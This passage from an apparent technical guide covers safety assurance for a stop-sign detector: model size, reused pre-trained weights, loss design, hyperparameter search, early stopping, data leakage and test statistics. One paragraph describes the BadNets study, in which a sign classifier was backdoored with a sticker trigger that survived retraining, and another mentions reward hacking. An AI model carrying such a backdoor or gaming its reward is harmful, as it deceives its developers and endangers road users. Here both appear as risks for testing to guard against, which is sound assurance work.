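where L is the loss, N is the number of neurons in use and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

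The formula does not support the entry's claim because it leaves out the safety requirements. Suppose that one network has 1,000 neurons and a loss of 0.20, and another has 600 neurons and a loss of 0.23. With λ at 0.0001 the totals are 0.30 and 0.29, so the formula favours the smaller network whether or not it meets SR1. The neuron count also changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and developers usually penalise the size of the weights or remove neurons afterwards. To support the claim, a team would have to train networks of many sizes, test each against the requirements and keep the smallest that passes. Even then, a smaller network that the team did not try might also pass.

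The classical case for small models is that large ones overfit. One version of the argument can be written down exactly. Suppose that training picks a model from a finite set H, using n independent examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where error is the fraction of examples that the model gets wrong and |H| is the number of models in the set. The smaller the set, the closer the training error is to the truth.

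This guarantee gives no useful information about modern detectors. A network with three million parameters of 8 bits each can take 2 to the power of 24 million forms. With 12,000 training images, the term under the square root is about 693, so the bound is the training error plus about 26, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the added term to 0.05, with δ also at 0.05, would limit the model to about ten such parameters. Modern networks do better on new images than this theory can explain.

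Experiments also show that a larger model does not always do worse on new data. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit every training example. The error then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A model at the peak has almost no freedom in how it fits the data, including the noise, whereas a larger model can fit the same data in many ways and training tends to find a smoother one. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in modern image networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), with a higher peak when some labels were wrong. A team that shrinks a large network step by step could therefore increase its error on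 new data before reducing it. The team would have to measure whether a given detector has such a peak and where it lies.

Double descent concerns new data of the same kind as the training data. When conditions change, recent evidence mostly favours larger models, up to a point. Pathak and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.78 between a detector's size and the share of its score that it kept on degraded images. The gain levelled off, since a backbone with 195 million parameters was about as robust as one of the same depth with 303 million. In weather tests by Mahin and colleagues, the medium YOLOv8 beat the small one in clear weather and on average in bad weather. Neither study can show that size alone caused the difference, because the larger models in Pathak's study often had different designs too, and Mahin and colleagues trained each model only once.

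Both results count against choosing the smallest model that passes. Such a model is likely to pass by a narrow margin, and the evidence suggests that it will lose more performance in fog or darkness, which MLR2 covers. Better reasons to prefer a small network are that it runs faster on the car's computer and that it may be possible to verify formally, by proving mathematically that a property holds. Paterson and colleagues note that such proofs do not yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. A frame rate or a completed proof in the log justifies the choice better than an appeal to simplicity.

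### Starting from a pre-trained model

Few teams train a detector from scratch. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from the weights of a network in an autonomous truck's perception system. They argue that the two driving scenes have similar features, so the old weights will be close to the ones needed for the car, and training will be faster "without compromising the safety requirements". Faster training is plausible, but they offer no evidence for the safety claim. A truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's, and the truck's network may have been trained on signs from another country.

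The gap is wider if nobody knows how the truck's network was trained. One problem is that the log doesn't show whether the earlier training included images that are now in the internal test data or verification data, which is a real possibility when both teams use public datasets. If it did, the model's scores on that data may overstate how well it performs on new images. The safest remedy is to collect test images after the date of the old weights, since the earlier training cannot have included them.

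A reused network may also have inherited a fault that ordinary tests will miss. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg deliberately trained a sign classifier to identify a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign, while otherwise working normally. After they retrained the network for another task, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. An accidental fault could survive retraining in the same way. Tests with stickers, graffiti and unusual mountings can find some of these faults but cannot rule them all out, and the safety case should state the remaining uncertainty.

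Finally, the team can check whether the old weights help the detector meet the safety requirements by training the same architecture from a documented starting point and comparing the two detectors in each condition. If the truck's weights lead to worse results for small signs in fog, the claim that they do not compromise safety is false, however much time they saved.

The reputation or size of a model's pre-training is weak evidence of its robustness. Pathak and colleagues found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.42 between the amount of pre-training data and robustness. Good pre-training can still help a lot. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector built by freezing a large pre-trained backbone and training only the parts on top of it. The paper reports the best results to date on a standard benchmark and a pronounced lead on COCO-O, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. The developers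 trained far fewer parameters than those of competing detectors, but the frozen backbone still has to run on every frame, which may take more computing power than a car has.

The idea of freezing part of a network could also be applied to the safety case to save work. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) notes that even a small change in the development data can affect a model unpredictably. Under current practice, a team that retrains a model in service has to go through the whole of AMLAS again. The paper proposes keeping parts of the safety case fixed and re-assessing the others.

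Their process begins while the first model is in development. The team searches the safety case for assumptions that could stop being true and builds monitors for them, such as a moisture sensor that warns when fog exceeds the level at which the sign classifier performed well. When a monitor gives a warning, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may restrict where the car drives instead of changing the model. If they retrain it, they freeze what they can, repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and update the monitors.

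Suppose the team wants the detector to recognise the hand-held stop signs that road workers use. The records of how people labelled the older images can stay as they are. The team would need to review the requirements, because SR1 was derived from signs on posts. It would also need to repeat all the internal tests and verification on both old and new signs, because new final layers can change the output for every image even if the backbone is unchanged. Most of the effort saved would therefore be in paperwork and data collection, with little saved in testing.

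Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models built incrementally. They also lack guidance on when to gather new data, split a class or restrict the system's use. Their proposal covers a model that already has its own safety case, so it does not apply to the truck's weights if they came without one. If the truck's developers do have a safety case, its evidence about data may be reusable, but its claims hold only for the truck and its roads. The stop-sign team also uses the old weights only as a starting point, so training may change all of them, leaving no frozen part for an earlier argument to cover.

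## Setting hyperparameters and running the training

Once a team has an architecture and starting weights, it must choose a loss, split the development data, set limits for the hyperparameter search, run the search, decide when each training run should end, and fix the software and hardware configuration. These decisions supply the evidence for G4.6, the claim that the hyperparameters are appropriate, and for the part of G4.7 that concerns training. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) warn in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that tuning "can make or break the whole system".

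### The loss

A detector's loss usually adds a penalty for wrong labels to a penalty for badly placed boxes. For labels the common choice is cross-entropy. If q is the network's estimate of the probability that a region holds a stop sign, and w is an extra weight on missed signs, the penalty is

−w ln q if the region holds a stop sign, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

Raising w pushes the network towards reporting more signs. Suppose that a fraction p of the regions that look a certain way really do hold stop signs. The output with the lowest average penalty is then

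q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 10, the network should output about 0.53 for regions that contain a sign one time in ten. A team that reports every detection above 0.5 would catch those signs but also report nine false alarms for each one, which could breach SR2, the limit on false detections. The decision software would also be wrong to treat 0.53 as a roughly even chance of a sign.

Lowering the reporting threshold of an unweighted network to 0.09 would have the same effect as the weight if the network had learnt perfectly, and the team could adjust the threshold later without retraining. A weight is more useful when the network is too small to learn every class well, because it directs the network's limited capacity towards stop signs. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to consider such trade-offs, and give an example log entry in which the threshold is chosen to keep false positives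 in the development data below a stated number. One sign of a badly chosen loss is that the total loss keeps falling while the miss rate for stop signs stays flat, because the improvement comes from easier or more common classes.

The team may also add a regularisation term to discourage overfitting, usually a penalty on large weights:

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With learning rate η, each training step becomes

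θ ← (1 − 2ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the slope of the loss. If η is 0.01 and λ is 0.0005, every step shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000. A weight that the data gave no reason to keep would fall to 37% of its value after 100,000 steps. If λ is too large, the detector does badly even on its training images. If it is too small, the detector does well on those images and badly on the validation set.

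Paterson and colleagues suggest mix-up, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels and also helps reduce overfitting. They ask the team to record the improvement from each such technique, so the team needs a run with the technique and one without.

### Penalties taken from a hazard analysis

A training decision provides the best safety evidence when a reviewer can trace it from a hazard to a term in the loss. Two linked projects on sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail, come closest to this. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree on the best doses. Both projects used reinforcement learning to recommend doses.

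Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started from the hospital's workflow, in which a doctor chooses doses, sees the program's recommendation, then makes the final decision. They searched this workflow for hazards, identified a sudden change in vasopressor dose as a major one, and redesigned an existing model to meet requirements that control this hazard. This gave the program's designers a safety requirement to work to before any clinical trial.

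*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London. The program's original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia identified the lack of any rule against obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard. Clinicians then defined four unsafe scenarios, and the team used a database of intensive-care records to count how often doctors had acted in these ways.

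| Patient's condition | Unsafe action | Decision points with this condition | Doctors took the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor, little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal or raised blood pressure, already overloaded with fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

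Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, and retrained the program. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%). The original program recommended 20,079 unsafe decisions, and the retrained one recommended 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors made. This change is easier to check than most entries in a model development log, because a reviewer can follow the steps from hazard to scenario to penalty, and a rise in unsafe recommendations would have refuted the claim that the penalty helped.

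Retraining removed only about 6% of the original program's unsafe recommendations, because a penalty discourages an action without ruling it out. A few lines of ordinary code could detect all four scenarios and block the dose, although somebody would have to decide which dose to give instead. The researchers counted unsafe decisions on the training dataset, so the figures do not show how the program would treat new patients. They chose the 30 points by trial and error, and a safety case should list the other values they tried.

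Some of the labels may also be wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages, and that the data probably includes dying patients whom doctors had stopped treating. The penalty would train the program to avoid decisions that were right for these patients. The four counts of unsafe decisions behind the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Overlap between the scenarios or a misprint could explain the difference.

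After retraining, the estimated value of the program's decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors' decisions. Festor and colleagues expected a fall because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. Because the rewards differ, comparing the two values cannot show whether patients would do as well under the retrained program, although York's account describes its performance in expected survival as still great.

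For the stop-sign detector, the equivalent would be a loss that penalises missing one sign in every frame more heavily than missing many signs in a few frames each, even when the total number of misses is the same, because only the first sends the car through a junction without stopping. The team could then measure how often the detector misses a sign in every frame, with and without the extra term.

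*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and calls the result AMLAS-RL. A training plan replaces the development data and covers matters including the choice of simulator, how each practice episode ends and how the team tracks progress. The development log must include the reward function and any separate cost function, partly because of reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to score well that nobody wanted. Candidate models may use different reward functions, so the team compares them on the safety requirements instead of on reward.

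The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time. Chance could move that figure by three points either way, so it is weak evidence that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. When the verification team started the vehicle close to an obstacle, it reached the goal in 57.6% of missions and spent an average of 23.48 time steps in unsafe zones, failing two of the three requirements.

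The example also shows why the log should include the reward as code. The printed formula subtracts a collision penalty of −10, which adds 10 points to the reward when the vehicle crashes. Since the vehicle crashed in only 7.56% of the internal trials, the code probably had the right sign. A short automatic test would show whether a collision lowers the reward.

### Splitting the development data

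The cheapest way to compare settings is to set aside one validation set, but the result then depends on which images happen to be in it. In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides the development data into k parts, or folds. It trains k models, each on all the folds but one, and tests each on the fold it has not seen:

CV = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₖ) / k,

where Eⱼ is the average error on fold j of the model trained without it. Every image serves once for validation, and the spread of the k errors gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the split. The cost is k training runs for every setting, so 40 settings with five folds take 200 runs. Hawkins and colleagues also mention leave-one-out, in which each fold is a single example. It suits a few hundred patient records and a quick model. With 12,000 images it would take 12,000 runs per setting.

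Cross-validation evaluates a training procedure. The team usually then trains a final model on all the development data and first evaluates that model in the internal test.

The formula works only if each fold is new to the model it tests. Suppose a team has 60 cropped images from six drives, ten nearly identical frames from each, and wants to tell stop signs from no-entry signs. Its crude model copies the label of the most similar training image, and its similarity measure scores two images taken in the same light as more alike than two images of the same sign.

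| Drive | Sign | Light | Most similar training image, frames split at random | Most similar training image, split by drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | Noon | Drive A: correct | Drive D: wrong |
| B | Stop | Dusk | Drive B: correct | Drive E: wrong |
| C | Stop | Fog | Drive C: correct | Drive F: wrong |
| D | No entry | Noon | Drive D: correct | Drive A: wrong |
| E | No entry | Dusk | Drive E: correct | Drive B: wrong |
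| F | No entry | Fog | Drive F: correct | Drive C: wrong |

If the team assigns individual frames to folds at random, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training data and the model scores 100%. If the team keeps each drive in one fold, the model scores zero, as it would on a new road. A real detector would score between these extremes, but random assignment would always overstate its performance. Two drives past the same junction show the same sign, so the team should group images by place as well. In medicine, the group is the patient. The sepsis records contain a series of decisions for each patient, so a random split would test a model on patients whose records were also in its training data.

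A team that suspects a bad split can repeat the cross-validation with the data grouped by drive and compare the scores. A large drop means the earlier score reflected memorization of particular drives.

### Setting the search space and the budget

The search space lists the hyperparameters the team will vary and the range for each. For the stop-sign detector, it might look like this, with illustrative ranges.

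| Setting | Range | Sign of a bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.1 | Too high: the loss jumps about. Too low: it is still falling when the run ends |
| Regularisation strength λ | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Too high: poor on training images. Too low: poor on validation images only |
| Weight on missed stop signs, w | 1 to 10 | Too low: fails SR1. Too high: fails SR2 |
| Input width in pixels | 960, 1,280 or 1,920 | Too low: misses distant signs. Too high: under 30 frames a second |

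The table includes the input width because image preparation also affects the result. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats such preprocessing choices as hyperparameters. A team that tries three ways of brightening dark images and keeps the best has run a hyperparameter search.

If the best value found is at the edge of the search range, a better one may lie outside it. Learning rates also need to be sampled on a logarithmic scale. If the team sampled them evenly between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of the trials would use a rate above 0.01, leaving few to test lower rates.

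Adel and colleagues describe three ways to search for hyperparameters. Grid search tries every combination of chosen values. It finds the best combination only among the points on the grid, although they write that it leads to an optimal solution. The number of runs also grows quickly, and five hyperparameters with four values each take 1,024 runs. Random search draws combinations from the ranges, so 25 runs test 25 different learning rates, compared with five in a five-by-five grid. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which combination to try next. It may need fewer runs, but it is harder to run in parallel.

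Random search has a simple formula for the budget. The chance that at least one of n trials falls in the best fraction a of the search space is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

A random search of 25 trials has a 72% chance of finding at least one setting in the best 5% of the search space, and 60 trials raise the chance to 95%. These chances don't depend on the number of hyperparameters, but even the best 5% of a badly chosen space may perform poorly.

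### What "we tuned the parameters" leaves out

Two teams can tune the same models in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with several optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, including Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They first varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD did better than Adam. When they also tuned a small constant in Adam's formula, the difference disappeared. The useful values of that constant were very large, between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², where Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum, so a tie makes sense.

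Significance tests gave no protection. Such a test can show that one set of runs beat another by more than chance, but it has no way to account for the searches that nobody ran. Cooper and colleagues state the condition for a trustworthy conclusion in modal logic, the logic of what is possible:

¬(◇ₜ𝓑p ∧ ◇ₜ𝓑¬p).

Here ◇ₜ means "somebody could bring this about within computing time t" and 𝓑p means "the observer concludes p". The condition rules out a procedure that could lead the observer to conclude p under one search and the opposite under another.

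Their practical version resamples a large random search. They ran 200 trials for each optimiser, drew small samples from them 10,000 times, and reached a conclusion only if enough samples agreed. About 79% of the samples went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, which is enough to reject the claim if the threshold is 75% agreement, but not enough to conclude anything if it is 80%. A team comparing two detector architectures can do the same with trials it has already run.

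*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers programs that learn to control movement, with up to 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset. Most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Across the full search, hyperparameters caused more variation than the random seed, so repeating a few settings many times cannot make up for a narrow search. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), the best-performing optimiser changed with the tuning budget. One optimiser with seven settings to tune needed far more trials than its rivals to approach its best result.

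The number of trials affects what a validation score means, so it matters even if the final model passes and G4.6 does not claim that the chosen settings are the best. Suppose a team tries 50 settings, every resulting model has a true detection rate of 94% for stop signs, and the validation set contains 400 signs. If chance affects each model's score independently, the best of the 50 will score about 96.7% and appear to pass a 95% requirement that all of them fail. In practice the models are tested on the same signs, so their scores tend to vary together and the effect is smaller. A reviewer cannot estimate the effect without knowing the number of trials.

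The search may also reject a better setting for one that scored higher by chance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses "overtuning" for cases where heavy optimisation of noisy validation scores leads to a choice that does worse on unseen data. The damage is often small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), random searches of 30 trials that used the same data for tuning and scoring overstated performance slightly, and increasing to 100 trials in a follow-up on one small dataset made no meaningful difference. Most teams tune at least partly by hand, though, and the paper warns that manual tuning and Bayesian optimisation could do more harm because each new trial builds on earlier scores.

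There is no standard way to stop a hyperparameter search from favouring settings that happen to suit the validation data. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* proposes splitting the data differently for each trial, so that no setting benefits from one lucky split. A team can also keep some development journeys out of the search and use them once, to score the chosen setting. The strongest support for G4.6 is a stated search space, a stated number of trials and a result that holds when the hyperparameters change slightly. If the detector meets SR1 at a learning rate of 0.010 but fails at 0.008 and 0.012, it probably met SR1 by chance.

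### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping ends a training run before the network begins to fit noise. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a log entry in which the team stopped once the loss had stayed within ε for 10 iterations. As a formula, the run ends at the first iteration t for which

max(Lₜ₋₉, …, Lₜ) − min(Lₜ₋₉, …, Lₜ) ≤ ε.

A reviewer needs to know whether an iteration is one update of the weights or one pass through the training data, and the entry does not specify this. With 12,000 images in batches of 16, a pass contains 750 updates, and ten updates cover only 160 images, so the loss over ten updates is mostly noise. The entry also leaves unclear which loss L is. The description "associated with model learning" sounds like the training loss, and watching the training loss does not prevent overfitting. If each pass lowers it by 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the loss falls by 0.09 over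 any ten passes and the rule never applies, however badly the detector does on new images.

The more useful rule watches the validation loss V. Let bₜ be the lowest value of V up to pass t. The team stops at the first pass for which

bₜ₋₁₀ − bₜ < ε,

meaning that the last ten passes have improved the best result by less than ε, and restores the weights from the best pass. If V reaches its lowest point at pass 30 and then rises, the run ends by pass 40 and the team keeps the model from pass 30.

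This rule can also stop training too soon. Paterson and colleagues suggest learning-rate schedulers, which change the learning rate during training and usually lower it. The loss often levels off before a rate cut and drops after it, so the waiting period must be longer than the gap between cuts. Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent during training as well as with growing model size, so the error may fall again after a rise. The team should let at least one run continue well past the stopping point to see whether this happens.

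The validation loss can also be lowest at a different point in training from the one that best meets the safety requirement. A few very confident mistakes can push the loss up while the detector is still learning to find more distant signs. For the stop-sign detector, the team should plot the share of signs found in the worst weather condition beside the loss, and explain any run in which the two measures are best at different points. Using validation data to decide when to stop is another way of choosing a model by its score, so the validation result slightly overstates the stopped model's performance.

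### Fixing the tool chain

Hawkins and colleagues require the log to justify the development tools, naming the TensorFlow and PyTorch libraries as examples, and G4.7 relies on that justification. The choice between two mature libraries rarely affects safety much, but differences in details such as how they shrink images can matter more. If the car uses a different shrinking method from the one used in training, an image of a stop sign 16 pixels wide can lose much of what the detector learnt to recognise. A sign of this fault is that the same weights give different detections for the same frame in two parts of the pipeline. Adel and colleagues recommend unit tests for single steps, such as preparing the data, and integration tests for the steps together.

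Training runs are hard to repeat exactly. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the images, and Adel and colleagues suggest fixing the random seeds so that others can replicate the pipeline. Even with fixed seeds, the hardware can change the result. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and over many updates the tiny differences can lead to a noticeably different network. PyTorch can make many operations repeatable, though this usually slows training, and a new release or a different graphics card may still change the result.

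Cooper and colleagues define the log of a hyperparameter search as a record of every choice and measurement, complete enough to reproduce the search, including the code, seed, search settings and total running time. For a safety case, the team should also record the exact versions of the data, libraries and drivers, and the graphics card model. It can store the software in a container, a package that runs the same way on another machine.

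Whether a third party could repeat the run depends mostly on access to the data and code. The intensive-care data behind the sepsis study is open to anyone who applies, and Festor and colleagues share their code on request. A car manufacturer is unlikely to publish its road images, so a reviewer would have to work on the manufacturer's premises or hire an independent laboratory.

A successful repeat shows only that the record is accurate. Cooper's later thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), argues that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient, since a search that favours one conclusion will favour it again when repeated. A reviewer with a small budget should therefore ask for two runs of the chosen settings. The first, with the recorded seed, should closely match the logged results. The second, with a new seed, should still meet SR1 to SR3 on the validation journeys.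 If the first run doesn't match, the log is much weaker evidence for G4.6 and G4.7. If the second fails a requirement, G4.6 is in doubt.

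## Testing a model on the internal test data

Once the team has a trained model, it can open the internal test data. The team can check much of G4.2, the claim that the selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on that data, by simple counting. Its justification, J4.1, takes more work. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to use measures appropriate to the requirements and to document whether the results are sufficient, but they don't explain how to decide what is appropriate or sufficient. A reviewer will want to know whether the model could have seen the test images, whether the score measures the quantity in the requirement, and whether the test was large enough to distinguish a detector that meets the requirement from one that falls slightly short.

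### Keeping the test data apart

Data leakage in car camera images usually starts when near-identical frames are split at random between training and test sets. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation, and others described similar mistakes. Six of the ten prepared data or built models, and all six had encountered leakage in their studies or their work. Those who encountered it at work said they caught it in a pilot phase, long before production.

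To find near-duplicates, a team can use a pre-trained network such as CLIP to convert each image into a list of numbers, then find the training image whose list is closest to that of each test image. People then inspect the closest pairs. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) applied this kind of search to 20 splits of seven popular image datasets and found images shared between the training and test parts of every dataset, with leakage of up to 10%. It also found test images in the large datasets that developers use for pre-training, so a team that uses a pre-trained backbone should include the backbone's training images in the search if it can get them.

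Image similarity checks will miss some leaks that occur when the same place is recorded twice. One engineer interviewed by Babu and colleagues had found data recorded at one location while driving in two directions, so the same scene appeared in very different pixels. Comparing GPS positions catches this. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured distances in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, and found that about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. The dataset's designers had split the data by time, with moving objects such as cars in mind. Stop signs don't move, so a sign detector can learn to recognise the junction instead of the sign. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), mapping models scored significantly lower when researchers split such data by geography, and some earlier conclusions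 about which designs worked best may have been misleading.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a medical study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had images of the same patients in its training and test sets. Comparing the patient numbers in the two sets would have revealed the overlap. Without such records, unusual results may still suggest an overlap. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) mentions unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes. One of the carmaker's engineers noticed good results in scenarios with so little data that the team expected poor ones. It would be similarly suspicious if a detector trained on only a few dozen foggy images did as well in fog as in sunshine.

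Test data can also influence the model through preprocessing, for example if the team normalises the training images using the average brightness of all its images, including the test images. This fault may matter little, although textbooks stress it. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran leaky and clean versions of the same procedure on 2,047 tabular datasets and compared the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Fitting normalisation and similar steps on all the data never raised the AUC by more than 0.005. Copies of test rows in the training data raised it by more than 0.07 in extreme settings, and the effect was larger for models with more capacity to memorise. Roth leaves open whether this holds for images. It probably does, since a large detector can memorise a lot, so a team with little time for checking should look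 first for duplicates and for places that appear in both the training and test images.

Augmentation needs more care than normalisation, because it produces near-duplicates. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the team adds synthetic images because it has too few images of heavy rain. If the team makes a rainy copy of a clear photograph before it splits the data, the clear version can end up in the development data and the rainy one in the internal test data. This would inflate the model's score for heavy rain, where the team has the fewest real images. Splitting the data before augmenting it avoids this.

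Some of these checks can run automatically. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a code editor extension that looks for leakage in notebooks, where many developers write their experiments, and suggests corrections. A tool that reads code can find a normalisation step in the wrong place, but it cannot detect that two drives passed the same junction. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) tests the split by leaking images on purpose. On a clean split, adding 10% to 20% of leakage greatly improved the score. On a split that already leaked, the score never rose by more than 5%. KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark, already leaked by this test. The method takes several extra training runs, and a small rise could also mean that the detector had little room to improve, so it works better as an additional check than as the only one.

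### What surveys of leakage found

For the best-known survey of leakage, a 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 papers from 17 fields that had found errors in a total of 329 machine-learning studies by other researchers. Leakage appeared in every field. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), gave a total of 294 studies. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 studies in 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 that one review of legal research had examined. These totals depend on who looked for errors, so they are little help in estimating how common leakage is in general. Kapoor and Narayanan treat them as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

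*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed research on large language models in computer security and reported leakage in 57% of the papers. In its experiments, including a fifth of the test data in the training set raised the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.08 to 0.11 for models that detect vulnerable code.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish science from engineering, where a company can release a model on a small scale to see whether it performs as promised, and a rough idea of performance is often enough. This doesn't help the stop-sign team much, because even a limited release of a bad detector puts people at risk, and a detector that finds 93% of signs does not meet a 95% requirement. Much like a scientist, a safety engineer here has to support a precise claim with one set of data.

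They looked most closely at civil war prediction, where several papers had claimed that complex models beat an old statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage, and they could not have found any of the errors by reading the papers. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore ask for more than a statement in the log that the data sets were separate. Useful evidence would include the list of drives and places in each set, the shortest distance between a test junction and a training junction, the most similar pairs of images, and the code that made the split. Reviewers may not think to ask for this evidence. The design and verification engineers interviewed by Babu and colleagues had never come across leakage in their work, and they thought about test data mainly in terms of how well it represented the road.

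### Measures that match the requirement

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of how well a model detects anything rare. If one frame in a hundred contains a stop sign, a detector that never reports one is 99% accurate.

SR1, the detection requirement, is tested by measuring recall on only the frames with a stop sign within 80 metres. SR2, the limit on false detections, is tested by measuring the share of frames without a stop sign in which the detector reports one. Precision is not a substitute for this second measure because it depends on the mix of frames. Suppose the detector finds 95% of signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the frames without one. If half the test frames contain a sign, its precision is 99%. On a road where one frame in a hundred contains a sign, its precision is 49%. Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of samples of every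 road sign, so their data will not have the same mix as a real road. SR3 is tested by measuring distances in metres. It gives no rate, so the team also has to state what share of detections must fall within the 1.2 metres.

A confusion matrix counts each kind of misclassification separately, which matters because some are worse than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts eye patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation. It labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist made the same error 20 times on the same patients. For the stop-sign detector, the team would want to count stop signs read as give-way signs separately from those read as speed limits, because the car should at least slow down for a give-way sign. The team should set the confidence threshold on validation data before testing.

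A single average can also hide a group of cases on which the model fails. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure, whose training data was 93.6% male. If a test set had the same mix, and a model was right for 96% of the men and 80% of the women, its overall score would be 95%. In another of their examples, a team reviews its misclassified images, finds that bright sunlight causes a disproportionate number of failures, and then collects more images in bright sunlight.

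The team should decide on these groups before the test. Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing* sets out the testing process from Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing how suppliers develop software for cars. The process calls for test scenarios defined by conditions such as weather and road surface, the frequency of each scenario in the test set, and criteria for starting and finishing the tests. Defining "fog" and the pass mark in advance reduces the temptation to move frames the model gets wrong into another category. The process also includes two tests of the model, one as trained and one in the converted form that goes into the vehicle, and the second is the one that bears on the car's safety.

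### How many frames are enough

Suppose the team tests one model once, on 1,000 frames each showing a different stop sign, and the detector is right in 958 of them. The observed rate of 95.8% is above the 95% in SR1. However, a different set of 1,000 signs would have given a slightly different rate, and a detector with a true rate of only 94% would score 95% or more in about one in ten such tests.

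A confidence bound allows for this. The Wilson lower bound for an observed rate p̂ in n independent frames is

L = [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided bound at 95% confidence. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the bounds would lie below the detector's true rate. Here

L = (0.958 + 0.00135 − 0.01052) / 1.00271 ≈ 0.946.

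The bound is 94.6%, so the test does not establish whether the detector meets SR1. With 9,580 correct out of 10,000 independent frames, the bound would rise to 95.5%, and the test would support the claim that the detector meets SR1.

The team can also work backwards. The bound reaches a required rate p₀ when

n ≥ z²p₀(1 − p₀) / (p̂ − p₀)²,

which gives about 2,010 independent frames for an observed rate of 95.8%. With only 1,000 frames, the detector would have to be right in 962. That is a demanding pass mark, and a detector with a true rate of 96% would miss it about six times in ten. If the team wants such a detector to pass nine times in ten, it needs about 3,700 independent frames.

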